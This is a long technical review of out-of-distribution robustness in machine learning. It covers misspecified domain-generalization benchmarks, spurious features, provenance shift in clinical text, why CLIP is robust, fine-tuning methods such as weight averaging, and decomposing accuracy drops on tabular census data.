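A high average score on a test set is poor evidence that a model avoids spurious features if the average can hide the harm they cause. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a benchmark with accuracy on the line can't test robustness to spurious features at all. They call such a benchmark misspecified, meaning that its shift doesn't test what it is supposed to. Teney and colleagues used the same word for a different problem, a training objective that rewards harmful features.

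Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with models that detect a collapsed lung. In one dataset, many X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients. But if the test hospital also takes many X-rays after treatment, the tube is a useful clue there too, and the model gets a good OOD score.

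A benchmark is well specified if a model that uses only the reliable features has higher OOD accuracy than one that uses every feature that helped in training. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes two shifts that can make a benchmark well specified. The correlation between the spurious feature and the label can reverse, or the feature's signal can become so weak relative to its noise that using the feature lowers OOD accuracy.

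A simple case shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let a classifier see two independent measurements, one of an animal's shape and one of the background. Multiplied by y, the shape measurement has mean a and variance 1 everywhere. The background measurement has mean b and variance 1 in training, but mean b′ and variance τ² in the OOD data. With enough data, the best linear classifier gives the measurements weights a and b, so its accuracies are

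ID: Φ(√(a² + b²))

OOD: Φ((a² + bb′) / √(a² + b²τ²))

A classifier that uses only the shape has an accuracy of Φ(a) on both. The benchmark is therefore well specified if

(a² + bb′) / √(a² + b²τ²) < a

For example, let a be 1 and b be √3, and keep the noise the same.

| Background signal OOD, relative to ID | OOD accuracy with both features | OOD accuracy with shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.7% | 84.1% |
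| Half as strong | 89.4% | 84.1% |
| One third as strong | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| None | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | 15.9% | 84.1% |

A model that ignores the background does better under the shift only if the background loses more than two thirds of its signal. If the signal stays the same, the background's noise must grow to more than 2.2 times its original standard deviation. When the signal falls to half strength, the model that uses the background loses 8 points and looks fragile, but a model that ignored the background would do worse.

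### Which benchmarks pass

According to Stanford HAI, the researchers examined datasets from WILDS and DomainBed and judged many of the image datasets misspecified because they showed accuracy on the line. The OODSelect results are consistent with this, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.95 on the full OOD sets of three DomainBed datasets (PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita).

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found only a few well-specified datasets. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between spurious features and labels. They also found that spurious correlations are a concern in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The OODSelect study, however, reports a correlation of 0.98 on the CivilComments data it used, so conclusions about a dataset can depend on which part of it serves as the OOD test.

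ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, has the required reversal. Colour is positively correlated with the label in two of its domains and negatively correlated in a third. The ordinary methods tested in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) did well on the first two and badly on the third. Adding another domain with the usual correlation to the training data hardly helped, but adding one with the opposite correlation brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. Whether a benchmark is a hard test therefore also depends on the training data.

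Accuracy on the line is weaker evidence of a bad benchmark than the argument implies. Suppose the background in the case above has no signal OOD, so the benchmark is well specified. A model with a = 1 that uses both features scores 97.7% ID and 69.1% OOD. If a better architecture raises a to 2, the scores become 99.6% and 93.5%. The two accuracies rise together, although each model would do better OOD if it ignored the background. Models trained by ERM may all use the spurious feature heavily, so a plot of them can fail to show that the feature lowers their OOD accuracy.

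The absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. Small or repetitive test sets can scatter the points, and Sanyal and colleagues produced reversals using wrong labels and nuisance features. Someone testing whether a model relies on chest tubes still has to check that the relation between tubes and diagnosis changes out of distribution.

### Why ordinary training wins on DomainBed

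DomainBed tests domain generalisation, which means training on several kinds of data, or domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and testing on another, such as sketches. In the published version of the DomainBed study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen algorithms, and none beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation.

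Misspecified benchmarks would explain why better methods were so hard to find. Many of the specialised methods try to ignore features whose relation to the label varies between domains. In the table above, with the background signal at half strength, a method that did this perfectly would lower OOD accuracy from 89.4% to 84.1%, so it would appear to fail even though it worked as intended.

A related explanation is that the test domains mostly contain new kinds of images. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region that the training data didn't cover, from correlation shift, where a spurious correlation changes or reverses. Going from photographs to sketches is mainly a diversity shift, so a method designed to remove spurious correlations has no particular advantage there.

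But the methods may also fail for a reason unrelated to the benchmarks. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that the methods work best on simple spurious features that change a lot, such as the colours in ColoredMNIST, and may do poorly on the subtle, complicated shifts in DomainBed. In that case, ignoring the spurious features could help, but no current method would be able to identify them.

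Its ColoredMNIST experiment compared ordinary training (ERM) with training on grey images, which removes the colour cue. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69.0% OOD and the grey model scored 82.0%. With 2,000, they scored 90.0% and 93.0%, and IRM, which penalises unstable features, beat ERM by only one point. So even on a benchmark where ignoring the spurious feature helps, it may help little once the training set is large enough.

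### The case that harmful shifts are rare

The opposite reading is that benchmarks show accuracy on the line because correlations that help in-distribution usually still help after a real shift. Most of these datasets were not designed to make ERM look good. Even in WILDS, whose makers looked for shifts that lower performance, some datasets show a clear positive linear trend, and Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse correlation in any of their dataset pairs. Reversals are therefore probably uncommon. If so, keeping only the benchmarks without such a trend would make research less representative of the conditions in which people use models.

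On this view, a correlation that still helps on average in the new data isn't spurious. Someone who has to choose one model for every patient should also care about the total number of mistakes. In the opening example, out of every thousand cases, the new model gets 140 more right in the larger group and 30 fewer in the smaller one, so rejecting it because of the smaller group would mean 110 more errors.

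Salaudeen and colleagues respond that a correlation can persist in the new data and still harm some of the people in it. For example, a link between gender and occupation that reflects past discrimination may appear in both training and test data, so a model that uses it scores well on both. The proportions of the groups may also change. The new model in the example is better only while the smaller group makes up less than two thirds of the cases, and its share could be higher than that at a specialist clinic.

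Both positions are compatible with the evidence. The ID score is usually a sensible way to choose a model for the whole OOD population, at least when the tested models are reasonably varied and average OOD performance clearly rises with ID performance. But the chosen model may not be the best one for a particular kind of patient. If a hospital could identify the smaller group in the example, it could use the old model for that group and the new one for everyone else, which would raise overall accuracy from 68% to 71%.

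### Curves between subpopulations

Even when two groups are known, a model's accuracies on them may not be linearly related. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared accuracy on a dataset's majority group with accuracy on a minority group, for example when most training images pair an animal with its usual background and a few don't. The results formed an upward-bending curve like part of a parabola, which they call a "moon shape". They found it across architectures, settings, training lengths and degrees of group imbalance.

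In controlled experiments, the curve bent more when the spurious correlation in the training data was stronger. A plausible explanation is that models can reach fairly high accuracy on the majority group by using only the background, which doesn't help on the minority group. To get the remaining majority cases right, they have to recognise the animal, which improves accuracy on both groups.

When the relationship between majority and minority accuracy is curved, one can still predict the other as precisely as when it is linear, but extending a straight line from part of the curve gives wrong answers. Suppose three models score 60%, 80% and 95% on the majority and 20%, 30% and 70% on the minority. A line through the first two predicts only 37.5% minority accuracy for the third. Extrapolating from weak models would therefore greatly underestimate the minority accuracy of stronger ones, and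 extending the steep part of the curve downwards would underestimate that of the weak models.

### When the source of a text misleads

Medical datasets often combine records from several hospitals, and the hospital can become a spurious feature. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes. One hospital at first supplies notes selected because they are likely to mention substance abuse, and later supplies ordinary notes. A model that has learned to associate the hospital's abbreviations with substance abuse would keep overestimating it there.

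Tan and colleagues call this a provenance shift, a change in how a text's source relates to its label. They simulated it by resampling existing texts so that both sources and both labels were equally common. In training, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other had the positive label. In the OOD test, they swapped these shares. A classifier that predicted the label from the source alone would be right 80% of the time ID and 20% OOD.

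They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group a model handles worst. Across five runs with different random seeds, models with similar ID worst-group accuracy had quite different OOD worst-group accuracy, so developers could not have used the ID score to detect reliance on the source before a shift. Five similar runs can't rule out a trend among more varied models, but they show that the ID score is of little use for choosing between runs of the same method.

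The size of the shift predicted worst-group accuracy much better. For a fixed model, this accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' shares of positive texts, with an R² of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on three datasets. This relationship describes how one model's accuracy varies across shifts, rather than how different models compare under the same shift. A hospital could use it to estimate when a model will become too inaccurate, but only after measuring how quickly that model's accuracy falls as the shift grows.

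Tan and colleagues also tested methods for reducing the harm. The table gives the OOD worst-group accuracy of some of these methods on datasets covering drug abuse in clinical notes (SHAC), deaths among hospital patients (MIMIC-Location) and hate speech.

| Method | SHAC | MIMIC-Location | HateSpeech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
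| LISA, which mixes selected training examples | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |
| Repeating texts from rare groups | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding texts from common groups | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The two simplest methods did best. They balance the training data so that the source no longer predicts the label. Stopping ERM at a different point in training didn't solve the problem, even when Tan and colleagues used the OOD results to choose when to stop. Experiments that replaced the source with sex, race or genre of text gave much the same results.

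Balancing requires knowing the source of every training text. These experiments also had only two sources and two labels. With hundreds of hospitals, some supplying only a few positive notes, discarding texts to balance them all could leave very little to train on.

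## Pretrained image models: CLIP and fine-tuning

Most of the lines so far came from models that learned their task from a single dataset. Pretraining on other data can lift a model well above the usual line, and further training on the task tends to bring it back toward the line. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), for example, the pretrained model CLIP scored 63.4% on ImageNet and averaged 57.4% on OOD test sets before any training on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised its ID accuracy to 74.9% but lowered its OOD average to 56.6%.

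### Ways to use a pretrained model

Linear probing trains only a new last layer, called the head, on the task data. Fine-tuning trains all the weights further. Zero-shot prediction uses the pretrained model with no training on the task.

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It consists of an image network f and a text network g, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million images with captions. The training objective, a contrastive loss, rewards the networks for giving an image and its own caption similar features and for giving mismatched images and captions dissimilar ones. To classify a picture x, a user writes a short prompt t for every class c, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the class whose prompt is most similar:

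prediction = the class c with the highest cos(f(x), g(t_c))

A zero-shot model has no task-specific training data, so strictly speaking it has no ID accuracy. Researchers still plot its ImageNet accuracy on the x-axis to compare it with models trained on ImageNet.

### ImageNet models on other tasks

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks for three tasks. Pretraining raised both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on all three. On CIFAR-10.2 and the FMoW satellite images, the fine-tuned models fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, but further up. On the iWildCam animal photographs, they fell on a separate line, whose position also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small.

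Miller and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that camera angles explain the difference. ImageNet contains photos of objects from many angles, which could help a model with photos from a camera trap in a new place, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above.

ImageNet models can also classify CIFAR-10 pictures zero-shot, because ImageNet includes classes that match the CIFAR-10 ones. Miller and colleagues enlarged the pictures and compared only the scores for those classes. The models fell on a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Since they had never trained on CIFAR-10, their lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 suggests that its pictures are somewhat harder for current networks. The rest of the usual drop probably comes from training on CIFAR-10. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the line for models trained on CIFAR-10.

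### CLIP's large gains on ImageNet

CLIP's advantage was much bigger on shifts from ImageNet. OpenAI's own summary, *CLIP*, describes a model that matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet and closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the difference between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other test sets. CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop.

Drawings gave the most striking results. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists one of OpenAI's CLIP models at 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of the same classes. The line for ImageNet models predicts only about 14% on the sketches, even for a model with 68% on ImageNet. The CLIP model's effective robustness, its OOD accuracy beyond what the line predicts,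 was at least 28 points. On the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues used in 2020, an effective robustness of one or two points was a good result.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a large gain for that benchmark, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly.

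### Data or language?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so the 2021 results couldn't show which differences affected its robustness. Radford and colleagues had already found that architecture and size did not affect the robustness of their CLIP models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five other possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss.

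To isolate the effect of captions, researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. They trained a CLIP model on the images and this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with ImageNet's labels. On most shifts, both models followed roughly the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

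This test is less sensitive than ideal because the CLIP model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

The opposite experiment is more convincing. Fang and colleagues started with YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces robust models, and removed most of the language. They pretrained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that gives two altered copies of a picture similar features. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using the class as the label instead of the caption.

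| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The effective robustness of the two was similar. So a network can get CLIP's robustness from the images with hardly any language.

The other possible explanations for CLIP's robustness also failed. Accuracy varied considerably across more than a hundred combinations of prompts, but any increase in effective robustness was no larger than if the model had answered some questions at random. Models trained on ImageNet images with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of training images based on the earlier experiments with random subsets.

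Results from an image classifier with no text network support the same conclusion. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took a model pretrained on JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images, and matched its classes to ImageNet's using hand-made rules. Used zero-shot, the model had about as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

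The remaining explanation is the training distribution, but this explanation is rather broad. It could mean that varied images teach a network something general about objects, or that CLIP's training data included many sketches.

### A second ID test set

If two models were trained on different data, which one looks robust can depend on the choice of ID test set. For example, an ImageNet model and a YFCC model might both score 30% on ImageNetV2.

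| | ImageNet | YFCC | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| YFCC model | 35% | 45% | 30% |

The YFCC model looks more robust with ImageNet accuracy on the x-axis, because it reaches 30% OOD accuracy despite lower ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet model looks more robust with YFCC accuracy on the x-axis. These numbers are invented, but Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found the same contradiction in real models in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. Each group of models looked robust when the ID test came from the other group's training data.

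Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, x and y, at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

The line becomes a plane, and a model's effective robustness is its height above that plane. The plane fitted far better than the line for models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (a large public collection of captioned web images) or on mixtures of the two. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98.

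The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 6.0 points to 0.0. But Shi and colleagues had used these models to fit the plane, which pulls the average towards zero. A group of LAION-trained CLIP models that they downloaded later and didn't use in the fit gives a fairer test.

| OOD test set | ρ with ImageNet only | ρ with ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
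| ObjectNet | +6.9 | −1.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +38.9 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet-R | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| Average | +22.6 | +1.3 |

Nearly all of the gain disappears, and Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models aren't more robust than standard classifiers. This conclusion is fair under their definition but easy to misread. The CLIP models still recognise far more sketches than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score, so they are the better choice for classifying sketches. The plane shows that a LAION test score predicts this ability. That is unsurprising if LAION contains many sketches, because a test set drawn from it will contain some too.

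The method also requires a test set from each model's training distribution, so outsiders can't apply it to models with private training data.

### Taking the sketches out of the training data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the sketch explanation by removing images and retraining CLIP. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added the ImageNet training set. They used a CLIP model's features to find the ImageNet training image most similar to each test sketch. Then they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that, so the remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

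This removed 8.3 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 31 points above the 14% that the ImageNet line predicts. Close matches therefore explained only about 5 of the roughly 36 points by which the original accuracy exceeded that prediction. Exact copies could hardly have explained much, since only 3.1% of the test sketches had even a near-duplicate in LAION.

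But deleting the images closest to a sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the data. A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked a version of the data from which they had removed close matches to six test sets. They found that at least 6.4% of it, over 11 million images, was still sketches, paintings and other renditions. A model might learn what drawings look like from these images and what dogs look like from photographs, then combine the two to recognize a sketch of a dog.

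For the follow-up, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They discarded any doubtful image, which left 57 million photographs. They also removed stray images from the test sets, such as photographs among the paintings. Then they trained CLIP on three collections of equal size.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
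|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs alone probably wouldn't close the gap. The true loss may be slightly larger, because the classifier had 98% precision and about a million of the images it labeled as photographs could be something else.

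On the natural photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as one trained on all of LAION. CLIP's gain on these sets is much smaller than its gain on sketches, but it doesn't depend on having seen drawings. It may depend on having seen unusual angles and backgrounds, but these are harder to filter out than drawings, and nobody has done the equivalent experiment for them here.

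Most of CLIP's exceptional robustness therefore came from wider training data. This suggests that adding some examples of a known shift to the training data is an easy way to improve robustness to it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues got the best overall accuracy with between one and three photographs per rendition, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. There is less reason to expect robustness to shifts that the training data doesn't include. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP wasn't robust to synthetic shifts or adversarial attacks. There is less evidence for newer models such as SigLIP2. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) describes the robustness of vision-language models to naturally occurring difficult images as not yet rigorously evaluated, especially on tasks other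 than classification.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In models pretrained on large datasets, it rose, peaked, and then declined, and on ImageNetV2 it had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. Models that started from random weights had almost none at any point.

Losing effective robustness doesn't mean losing OOD accuracy. Their line for ImageNetV2 is approximately

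logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.92 · logit(ID accuracy) − 0.49

which gives 57% OOD accuracy at 70% ID accuracy, and 69% at 80%. Suppose a model has 70% ID and 60% OOD accuracy halfway through fine-tuning, and 80% and 69% at the end. Its effective robustness has dropped from 3 points to zero, yet it classifies 9 points more of the shifted images correctly. Both accuracies rose in this way in the experiments, so stopping at the peak would have been a bad idea for anyone who wanted correct answers.

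Fine-tuning doesn't always remove all of a model's effective robustness. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a model pretrained on JFT still had some at the end of fine-tuning. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) similarly found that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were less robust than zero-shot ones but still clearly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

More pretraining data raised the peak, up to a point. This qualifies the finding that training set size doesn't matter, which came from varying the amount of task data. Adding pretraining images from other sources can temporarily lift a model above the line.

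When they were most robust, the pretrained models made unusual mistakes, as expected from Mania and Sra's explanation of the line. Every standard model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best JFT model got 237 of these right, about a tenth, and the researchers who examined all 237 found no common feature. By the end of fine-tuning, the model's predictions resembled those of the standard models.

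Fine-tuning may reduce effective robustness by making a model forget what it learned in pretraining. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), a survey, reports that naive fine-tuning severely damages this knowledge. Andreassen and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. When they fine-tuned a small ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy normally fell from 69% to 39%. With the mixture, it kept 63%, but its effective robustness on the new CIFAR-10 test set was no better, so retaining accuracy on the old task evidently isn't enough to preserve robustness.

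### Distorted features

Fine-tuning can also lower OOD accuracy itself. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data and leaves the features of other inputs mostly unchanged, so a head that fits the changed features no longer fits the others. In a small linear example, the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by a number v. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

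Linear probing can change only v. It finds v = 2, which gives the right output everywhere, including for inputs it has never seen.

Fine-tuning changes v, b₁ and b₂ together. Since x₂ is 0 in every training example, changing b₂ has no effect on the training error, and b₂ stays at 1. If v starts at 0 and training takes very small steps, it ends with v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The model now computes

2x₁ + 1.25x₂

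This is perfect on the training data. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it gives 1.25 instead of 2.

The problem arises because the head starts untrained, and while v is still wrong, the feature changes to compensate. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing first, then fine-tuning from the resulting head. In the example, v then starts at 2, so there is no error left to correct and b₁ stays at 1. On the ten real shifts, the two-step method was 1% better ID and 10% better OOD than ordinary fine-tuning, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. The extra step takes little compute because it trains only the head.

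The theory requires good pretrained features and a large shift, so linear probing isn't a safe default. On CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small, fine-tuning beat linear probing on both test sets, and it could also do better OOD when the pretrained features were worse. These conditions may explain a contrary result in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025). Averaged over six training domains, linear probing gave the lowest OOD robustness, 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%. Some of the domains, such as quick drawings, are far from ordinary photographs, and a new head can't do much if the pretrained features don't suit the images.

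Feature distortion can't fully explain why adapting CLIP to ImageNet can reduce its accuracy under distribution shift. Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features without changing them, and average accuracy under distribution shift still fell slightly while ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points. A linear classifier can learn correlations specific to ImageNet even when the features are fixed.

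### Averaging the weights

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposed a simple compromise called WiSE-FT. Fine-tune the model as usual, then average each of its weights with the corresponding weight from before fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ are the zero-shot weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either original. Averaging works here because θ₁ was fine-tuned from θ₀, and accuracy turns out to stay high along the straight line between them. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a network with very poor accuracy.

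The comparison in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) includes WiSE-FT and two alternatives, TPGM and FLYP. TPGM limits how far the weights can move during fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes FLYP as fine-tuning both of CLIP's networks with the original contrastive loss.

| Method | ImageNet | Average OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4% | 57.4% |
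| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 56.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2% | 58.1% |
| TPGM | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| FLYP | 72.2% | 55.3% |

WiSE-FT had the best OOD accuracy of the five methods. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it gained about 1.5 points OOD but lost 4.7 points ID, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about three quarters of the inputs are OOD. TPGM gained 1.0 point OOD and lost 0.7 ID, which lowers that threshold to about 43%. A larger α would move WiSE-FT closer to the fine-tuned model and might give a better trade-off. The comparison used the same optimisation schedule for every method, which may not have suited them all equally.

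Averaging sometimes recovers out-of-distribution accuracy without reducing accuracy on the fine-tuning task. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a much larger CLIP model on a dataset of 200 kinds of bird. On one measure, accuracy on a bird dataset held out from training was 71.6% after fine-tuning and 82.3% after averaging with α = 0.5, while accuracy on the original birds rose from 91.1% to 91.5%. Averaging evidently recovered ability that the model had lost in fine-tuning. However, this was one training run on one subject, and the held-out data tested other categories of bird rather than new pictures of the original ones.

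Averaging with the zero-shot model helps only if that model already performs reasonably well on the task. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 improved every fine-tuning method tested on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other styles that CLIP already handles well. On iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is poor, the methods did better without WiSE-FT. A developer can check the zero-shot model's accuracy beforehand on some labelled task data.

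Another option is a model soup, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. *TRACER* (2026) describes these models as coming from a search over training settings. Model soups had the highest accuracy on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images in the 2025 comparison, but making one requires training all the models first.

Weight averaging also did comparatively well under Shi and colleagues' stricter measure, which uses two ID test sets. For CLIP models pretrained on LAION and fine-tuned on ImageNet, average effective robustness was 2.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 with WiSE-FT. Most of the advantage came from sketches and other renditions. Shi and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from this, because their measure depends on knowing a model's training distribution, which is unclear for an averaged model.

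## Tabular data: income, health and other records

A photograph usually contains enough to identify the object in it, so a picture of a dog should get the label "dog" wherever it was taken. But a row in a table may describe a person by a few variables, such as age, education and occupation, and leave out others that affect the outcome. Two people with identical rows can have different incomes because one lives where wages are lower. The relation between features and outcome can therefore change between places or years, even if every label is correct. This makes tables a separate test of whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy.

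*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark for studying such changes. Three of its five datasets come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a US census survey, and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, has recently moved house, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of traffic accidents and whether a taxi ride lasts more than half an hour. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, with 200 settings for each method on every shift, evaluating over 86,000 model configurations in total.

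### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Accuracy can fall because the new data contain more cases that were already hard, or because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. Liu and colleagues used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) to separate these two causes.

Nobody can compare outcomes for a kind of person who appears in only one of the two places. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If an input x has probability p(x) in the old data and q(x) in the new data, its weight is proportional to

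p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates on input x in the old and new data. The total increase in error is the sum of three parts:

- changed inputs, old to shared: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
- changed relation: E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]
- changed inputs, shared to new: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

Suppose 75% of workers in one state have office jobs and 25% work on farms, while another state has the opposite mix. The formula then gives the two groups equal weight in S. A model trained in the first state makes wrong predictions for 10% of office workers and 20% of farm workers there. In the second state, these error rates are 20% and 30%.

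| Mix of workers | Error rates from | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| First state | First state | 12.5% |
| Shared | First state | 15% |
| Shared | Second state | 25% |
| Second state | Second state | 27.5% |

The error rises by 15 points, of which 10 come from the changed relation and 5 from the changed mix. Real tables have too many combinations of values for this kind of counting. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell old rows from new ones, and give more weight to rows it can't confidently classify.

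Distinguishing these two kinds of shift helps developers choose a remedy. If the mix of inputs has changed, they can reweight the old data or collect examples of the unfamiliar groups. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, they may need new labels or additional variables.

### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict income in California. Its accuracy was about 81% there and 10.3 percentage points lower in Puerto Rico. They attributed 89% of the drop, or about 9.2 points, to a change in how income relates to the inputs, and the other 1.1 points to a change in the inputs themselves.

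The relation differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Since these jobs often require communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, Liu and colleagues added a variable for English proficiency from the census survey. This reduced the drop to 2.1 points. The same variable did not significantly improve the results when they tested models from California in South Dakota.

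A missing variable can therefore look like a changed relation, and the result of the split depends on which columns the table has. The language variable may have raised accuracy mainly by leading the model to predict low incomes more often in Puerto Rico, whether or not the model had learned how language affects pay. In the ACS data, 41.1% of the Californians but only 10.6% of the Puerto Ricans earn more than $50,000. Predicting that no one in Puerto Rico earns that much would be right 89.4% of the time, a higher accuracy than XGBoost reached even with the language variable.

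### When ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

Liu and colleagues selected seven shifts to cover a range of patterns and plotted the ID and OOD accuracy of every configuration.

| Task and shift | Drop | Share from changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.511 |
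| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.841 |

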